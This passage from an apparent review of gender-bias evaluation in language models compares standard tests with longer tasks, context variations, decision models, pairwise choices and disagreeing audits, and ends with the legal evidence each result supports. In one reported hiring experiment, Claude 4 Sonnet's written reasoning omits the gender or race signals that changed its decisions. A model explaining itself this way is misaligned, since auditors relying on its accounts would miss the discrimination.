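Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked whether a standard test of gender and occupation predicts what models write in longer texts. The standard test gives the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compares the probabilities of 11 male words, including "he" and "boy", with those of 11 female words. The longer tasks used the same 40 jobs:

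- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, of up to 1,000 tokens
- a profile of an imaginary person in that job who uses an AI product, of up to 150 tokens
- a simple paragraph about such a person for someone learning English, of up to 100 tokens

The models wrote 30 or 64 texts per job and task. A text counted as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male. The researchers calculated three scores for each task, averaging over the jobs:

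neutrality = mean of |P(male) − P(female)|

skew = mean of [P(male) − P(female)]

stereotype = mean of [P(stereotyped gender) − P(other gender)]

A model that always makes nurses women and carpenters men scores 1 on neutrality, 0 on skew and 1 on stereotype. A model that makes everyone a woman also scores 1 on neutrality, but it scores −1 on skew and 0 on stereotype, because half of the jobs are held mostly by women and half mostly by men.

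Seven models took both the standard test and the longer ones: three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM, all now outdated. The table shows how well the standard test's ranking of these models matched the ranking from each longer task, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a complete reversal:

| Task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
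| English lessons | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average correlation was 0.12. A developer who used the standard test to choose the least biased of the three Llama 2 models would have chosen correctly for three of the nine combinations of task and score, as many as expected from random guessing. A developer choosing among all seven models would have been wrong every time. Scores on the longer tasks didn't predict one another either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18 across nine models, including GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B.

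With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship. Lum and colleagues also treated the lowest skew or stereotype score as the least biased even when it was negative, so a model that wrote only about women would have ranked as the least biased on skew. Neutrality avoids that problem, but its correlations were no better. They reasonably conclude that there isn't yet evidence to justify using standard tests as proxies for realistic use. Anyone who uses one as a proxy needs to show that it predicts behaviour in the task in question.

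The longer tasks also only approximate real use. The researchers didn't collect prompts from parents or teachers, or measure whether the stories affected what children thought about jobs.

### Changing the surrounding text

Even an irrelevant sentence can change a test's result. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* tested five open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, on 360 sentences with a missing pronoun. In one, a mechanic calls a customer to say that "he" or "she" has finished a repair, and the model has to choose the pronoun. In some runs, an earlier sentence referred to the customer's car as "her car" or "his car", which gives no information about the mechanic's gender.

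The earlier sentence removed most of the correlations between the models' choices and gender stereotypes. In most models, the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's pronoun, so "her car" made a female mechanic more likely.

The researchers then asked whether a simple tendency, such as repeating the last pronoun, could explain this. If so, each sentence would have a fixed lean, which the earlier pronoun would shift in a regular way. That explanation failed for 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model. These percentages are unstable. For GPT OSS 20B, the figure was more than a quarter when the prompt listed the masculine pronoun first and 3% when it listed the feminine one first.

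A model may still have the stereotype when the correlation disappears. If "her car" makes "she" almost certain for both mechanics and nurses, there is little difference left to measure. The study is therefore stronger evidence that single-sentence tests can't predict pronouns in longer texts than that the models have no stable associations.

*Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) varied the context more systematically. It kept StereoSet's three options (stereotyped, counter-stereotyped and unrelated) and changed the country, the year, the style (such as gossip or a direct statement) and whether the observer was similar to or different from "you". Six models answered 50 items in 360 contexts each. A second version tested eight models on 4,229 items in 72 contexts each.

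Setting the scene in 1990 instead of 2030 raised the share of stereotyped answers by up to 9 percentage points. Gossip raised that share significantly in five of the six models in the larger grid, by 3 to 7 points. A dissimilar observer raised it by 13 points in DeepSeek V3.2 and 12 in Grok 4.1, but hardly at all in Claude Haiku 4.5.

Some of these changes may be correct, because the prompt asked which option "most people would consider typical", and stereotypes probably did seem more typical to people in 1990. The effect of the observer is harder to defend that way. In the three models for which Basu and Chakraborty report a comparison with the original StereoSet prompt, however, the average answer was 2 to 8 points less stereotyped with context. The averages combine gender with other categories, so they don't show how much gender stereotypes in particular depend on context.

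In a test of hiring, realistic details had the opposite effect. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) had models decide which candidates to interview, using pairs of applications that differed only in signals of race or gender. With short prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared when the prompts also included a company's name, location and description of its culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10%. These gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates, and were generally smaller for gender than for race.

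In one scenario, the candidate's gender or race changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs, yet its written reasoning never mentioned either. An auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the bias.

The details may have mattered partly because they changed how many candidates the models accepted. If a model accepts or rejects almost everyone, few candidates are close enough to the cut-off for gender to make a difference. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under the top-10% rule, so the researchers had to use an older version there. In a hiring test, the model should therefore accept about the same share of candidates as the employer does.

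### When only the top answer counts

Some software uses only a model's most likely answer. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) studied six "decision models", language models built to choose among fixed options and give a probability for each. One was TypeSafe AI's Jev, released in September 2026, and the others were open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters.

Each model answered 70 yes-or-no questions from DiscrimEval about people, for example about a loan or a visa. Each question was repeated with every combination of nine ages, five races and three genders. Five of the six models favoured women over men by an average of 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds, and the sixth showed no significant difference. Yang and colleagues had found no effect beyond that of rewording in such scenarios, but their measures, unlike Havinga's, ignored the direction of the effect.

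As with the biographies of professors and nurses, a shift this small changes the top answer only in close cases, for example when P(yes) is 48.8% for a man and 51.2% for a woman. Swapping a man for a woman changed 34 to 110 of the 3,150 top answers, or 1% to 3.5%. If a bank's cases were similar, swapping the applicant's gender would change the top answer for 1,000 to 3,500 of every 100,000 applications. But the 70 questions aren't a sample of any bank's cases, and a bank with more close cases would see more changes. Some of the changes were noise, since 1.4% of Jev's top answers changed when Havinga repeated all 9,450 requests to it unaltered.

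Looking only at the top answer can also make a preference look much stronger. The model clef-flash guessed the gender of children from short phrases that gave no clue to it. On average, "girl" received 59% of the probability split between "girl" and "boy", but it made up 89% of the top answers that named one of the two. Greedy decoding has the same effect. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) reports that bias often looks larger in generated text than in word probabilities. Neither measure is wrong, but an auditor should use the one that matches what the software does with the answer.

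The makers of decision models advise software developers to act only on confident answers. For k options, Jev's documentation suggests a minimum of 0.5 on this scale:

confidence = (k × highest probability − 1) / (k − 1)

An answer to a yes-or-no question counts as confident if its probability is at least 75%. A confident yes for a woman and a confident no for an otherwise identical man would require a shift of at least 2.2 in log-odds, the difference between 25% and 75%, so it is unsurprising that this happened in only one pair.

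Smaller shifts can still matter at the new cut-off. If "yes" has a probability of 75.5% for her and 74.5% for him, she gets an automatic approval and he has to wait for a human reviewer. A count of reversed answers would not include this difference.

The confidence rule also made one kind of error rarer but more often stereotyped. On BBQ questions that didn't contain enough information to answer, the model granite-switch named a person 347 times, and 76% of those answers matched the stereotype. The rule kept 212 of those answers, and 85% of them matched it. Stereotyped answers fell from about 264 to 180, but counter-stereotyped ones fell by a larger proportion because the model was less confident in them.

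The interface mattered even more. The same granite-switch model named a person in 61% of these questions when it answered through its decision interface, but in only 9% when it answered as an ordinary text model. A chatbot's good BBQ score is therefore little evidence of how a decision tool built from the same model will behave.

### One candidate at a time or side by side

An employer can ask a model about one candidate ("Should I hire Mary?") or ask it to choose between two ("Should I hire Mary or James?"). Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, adapted bias benchmarks so that models answered both kinds of question. They report detailed results for ten open models and further results for nine others. Their measure is the share of answers favouring one group minus the share favouring the other.

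Gender gaps were usually much larger when models chose between a man and a woman than when they judged each person separately. In scenarios where being chosen was an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no gap in separate judgements, but when it had to choose, the gap was 0.77 in favour of women, meaning it picked the woman nearly nine times in ten. The effect varied widely, and Qwen3 30B had a gap of only 0.04 in the same scenarios. When a question contained enough information for a correct answer, the two formats no longer differed significantly.

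Marcuzzi and colleagues interpret the larger gaps as hidden discrimination that comparison reveals. But comparison can also magnify a very small preference. Suppose a model assessing candidates separately approves Mary with a probability of 0.81 and James with 0.80, a gap of 0.01. If it has to choose between them and always picks the one with the higher probability, the gap becomes 1. That gap still matters when only one person can get the job, but it doesn't mean the model rated the other candidate much lower.

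Step-by-step reasoning widened the side-by-side gaps. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap rose from 0.24 without reasoning to 0.77 with it. But Apsel and Jones found that reasoning reduced some stereotyped associations, so its effect appears to depend on the task.

Letting models decline to answer didn't solve the problem either. On BBQ's gender questions, the models declined 80% to nearly 100% of the side-by-side choices. But how often a model declined was a poor guide to how evenly it chose in the remaining cases, so an evaluator should report both.

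### Ranking models against each other

Buyers may want to know which of two models is less biased. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten tests of occupational gender bias and ran them on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models nearly always gave neutral answers on two of the tests, BBQ and BiasAsker, but the other eight all detected bias.

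The eight tests didn't agree on which models were the most biased. To measure agreement, the researchers used Kendall's W, which is 1 if all tests rank the models identically and close to 0 if their rankings cancel out:

W = 12S / [m² (n³ − n)]

Here m is the number of tests, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank and the average total. W was 0.07, while random rankings would give about 0.12 on average. Only a value above 0.23 would have been significant, so the study rules out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

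Some disagreement is inevitable if each test is unreliable. Guey and colleagues split each test's questions into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the models alike. The best reliability was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and several tests were near or below zero. Even if two tests measure exactly the same thing, their expected correlation is only

√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

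For the two most reliable tests, this is 0.56. For BiasLab and OpinionQA, with reliabilities of 0.11 and 0.04, it is 0.07.

The researchers then added six weaker models to widen the differences between models. Several tests became more reliable, but their rankings still didn't agree significantly. Guey and colleagues take this as evidence that the tests measure different things. The evidence is limited because reliability was still only 0.22 for BiasLab and 0.13 for OpinionQA, and tests that unreliable would be unlikely to agree even if they measured the same thing.

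The direction of the bias is more convincing evidence for their explanation. When models had to choose a candidate, they favoured women by an average of 0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1. When they wrote descriptions of people, they leaned towards the stereotype by 0.57. A model can do both, so "less biased" has no clear meaning until a buyer specifies the task.

More questions would make a single test more reliable. To raise its reliability from r to a target t, an evaluator has to multiply the number of questions by

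t(1 − r) / [r(1 − t)]

To reach a reliability of 0.8, the hiring test would need about 38 questions instead of 12, the test of written descriptions about 248 instead of 40, and BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32. These estimates are rough because the reliabilities are uncertain. Adding questions wouldn't make a test of written descriptions predict hiring decisions.

The choice of model that writes the test questions can also change how chatbots rank. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) had seven language models write questions intended to provoke offensive answers about women, then put the questions to four chatbots. Llama 3 8B did worst overall but appeared to be the best when tested only with Mistral 7B's questions.

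### In defence of simple tests

Simple tests are still useful because they are cheap and easy to repeat. All of Havinga's requests to Jev, tens of thousands of short questions, cost about one US dollar. Each question also contains little text, which makes it easier for a developer to find out what caused a change.

These advantages matter most when a developer compares two versions of one model. Havinga found that "non-binary" made up 66% of Jev's guesses for children's phrases without a gender clue in version 1.13, but 47% in version 1.14. Software set to use the latest version switched automatically, so its developers might not have noticed the change without a test.

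Giving both versions the same questions also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose an old version gives 100 stereotyped answers to 1,000 questions and a new one gives 125. With two separate sets of questions, that difference could easily be chance. With the same set, the developer can look at only the questions whose answers changed. If 40 answers became stereotyped and 15 stopped being so, chance is an unlikely explanation, because random changes should go in both directions about equally often.

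A test on which current models score nearly perfectly can still help detect when a model gets worse. BBQ no longer distinguishes most leading chatbots from one another, but a new version of a chatbot that suddenly gave many stereotyped answers would stand out. A good score is weaker evidence that a model is unbiased, since its developer may have trained it on similar questions. A model's behaviour in longer texts may also change while its score stays the same. A change in score is a reason to test the model on the task it will be used for.

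### From a score to a claim

What an evaluator may claim depends on the kind of result:

| Result | Supported claim | Evidence still needed about use |
|---|---|---|
| A model prefers stereotyped sentences | It has an association that appears with these wordings | Texts from the intended task |
| A person swap shifts probabilities in one direction | These signals of gender affect it on these inputs | The cut-off and the number of close cases |
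| A person swap changes top answers more than repetition and rewording do | Gender changes some decisions in this sample | Real cases and the effect of human review |
| A new version scores worse on the same questions | Its behaviour on this test has changed | Whether the change appears in the real task |
| One model scores better than another | It did better on this test | Reliability, and agreement with tests of the intended task |

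A developer who controls the whole system can collect much of the missing evidence by running the exact model version with the real instructions, documents and cut-off. An outside auditor without access to those settings can report only on the model, not on the employer's use of it. Zollo and colleagues warn that a company could, even unintentionally, keep adjusting its test until the model looks fair, so the auditor should know which tests the company ran and discarded.

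The evidence a court needs depends on the legal claim. Zollo and colleagues describe two main doctrines in US law. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected characteristic such as gender. A person swap is directly relevant here, though the court would also need evidence that the employer acted on the model's answers. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral process produces an unjustified gap between groups. Proving it requires the selection rates of real applicants, which a person swap can't provide. A person swap would also miss a program that favours biographies written in a conventionally feminine or masculine style, as in *Social Norm Bias*.

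An employer can defend a gap by showing that the process serves a business purpose, but must stop using the process if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that purpose equally well. A court may therefore also need results from testing other models on the same task.

A test may also measure an output that is several steps away from the decision. In a simulation about race, Zollo and colleagues had five small models summarise identical CVs with different names. Each model's summaries scored almost the same across racial groups on a standard measure of quality. But when another language model chose whom to interview from Llama 2 7B's summaries, it selected White applicants about 5 percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic ones. The simulation can't show what a human manager would do, but it shows why an audit has to follow the model's output to the final decision.

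An insurer can't always justify a gender gap in its prices by showing that its model predicts risk correctly. Havinga cites the 2011 *Test-Achats* case, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a rule that had let insurers charge women and men different prices on the basis of accurate statistics.
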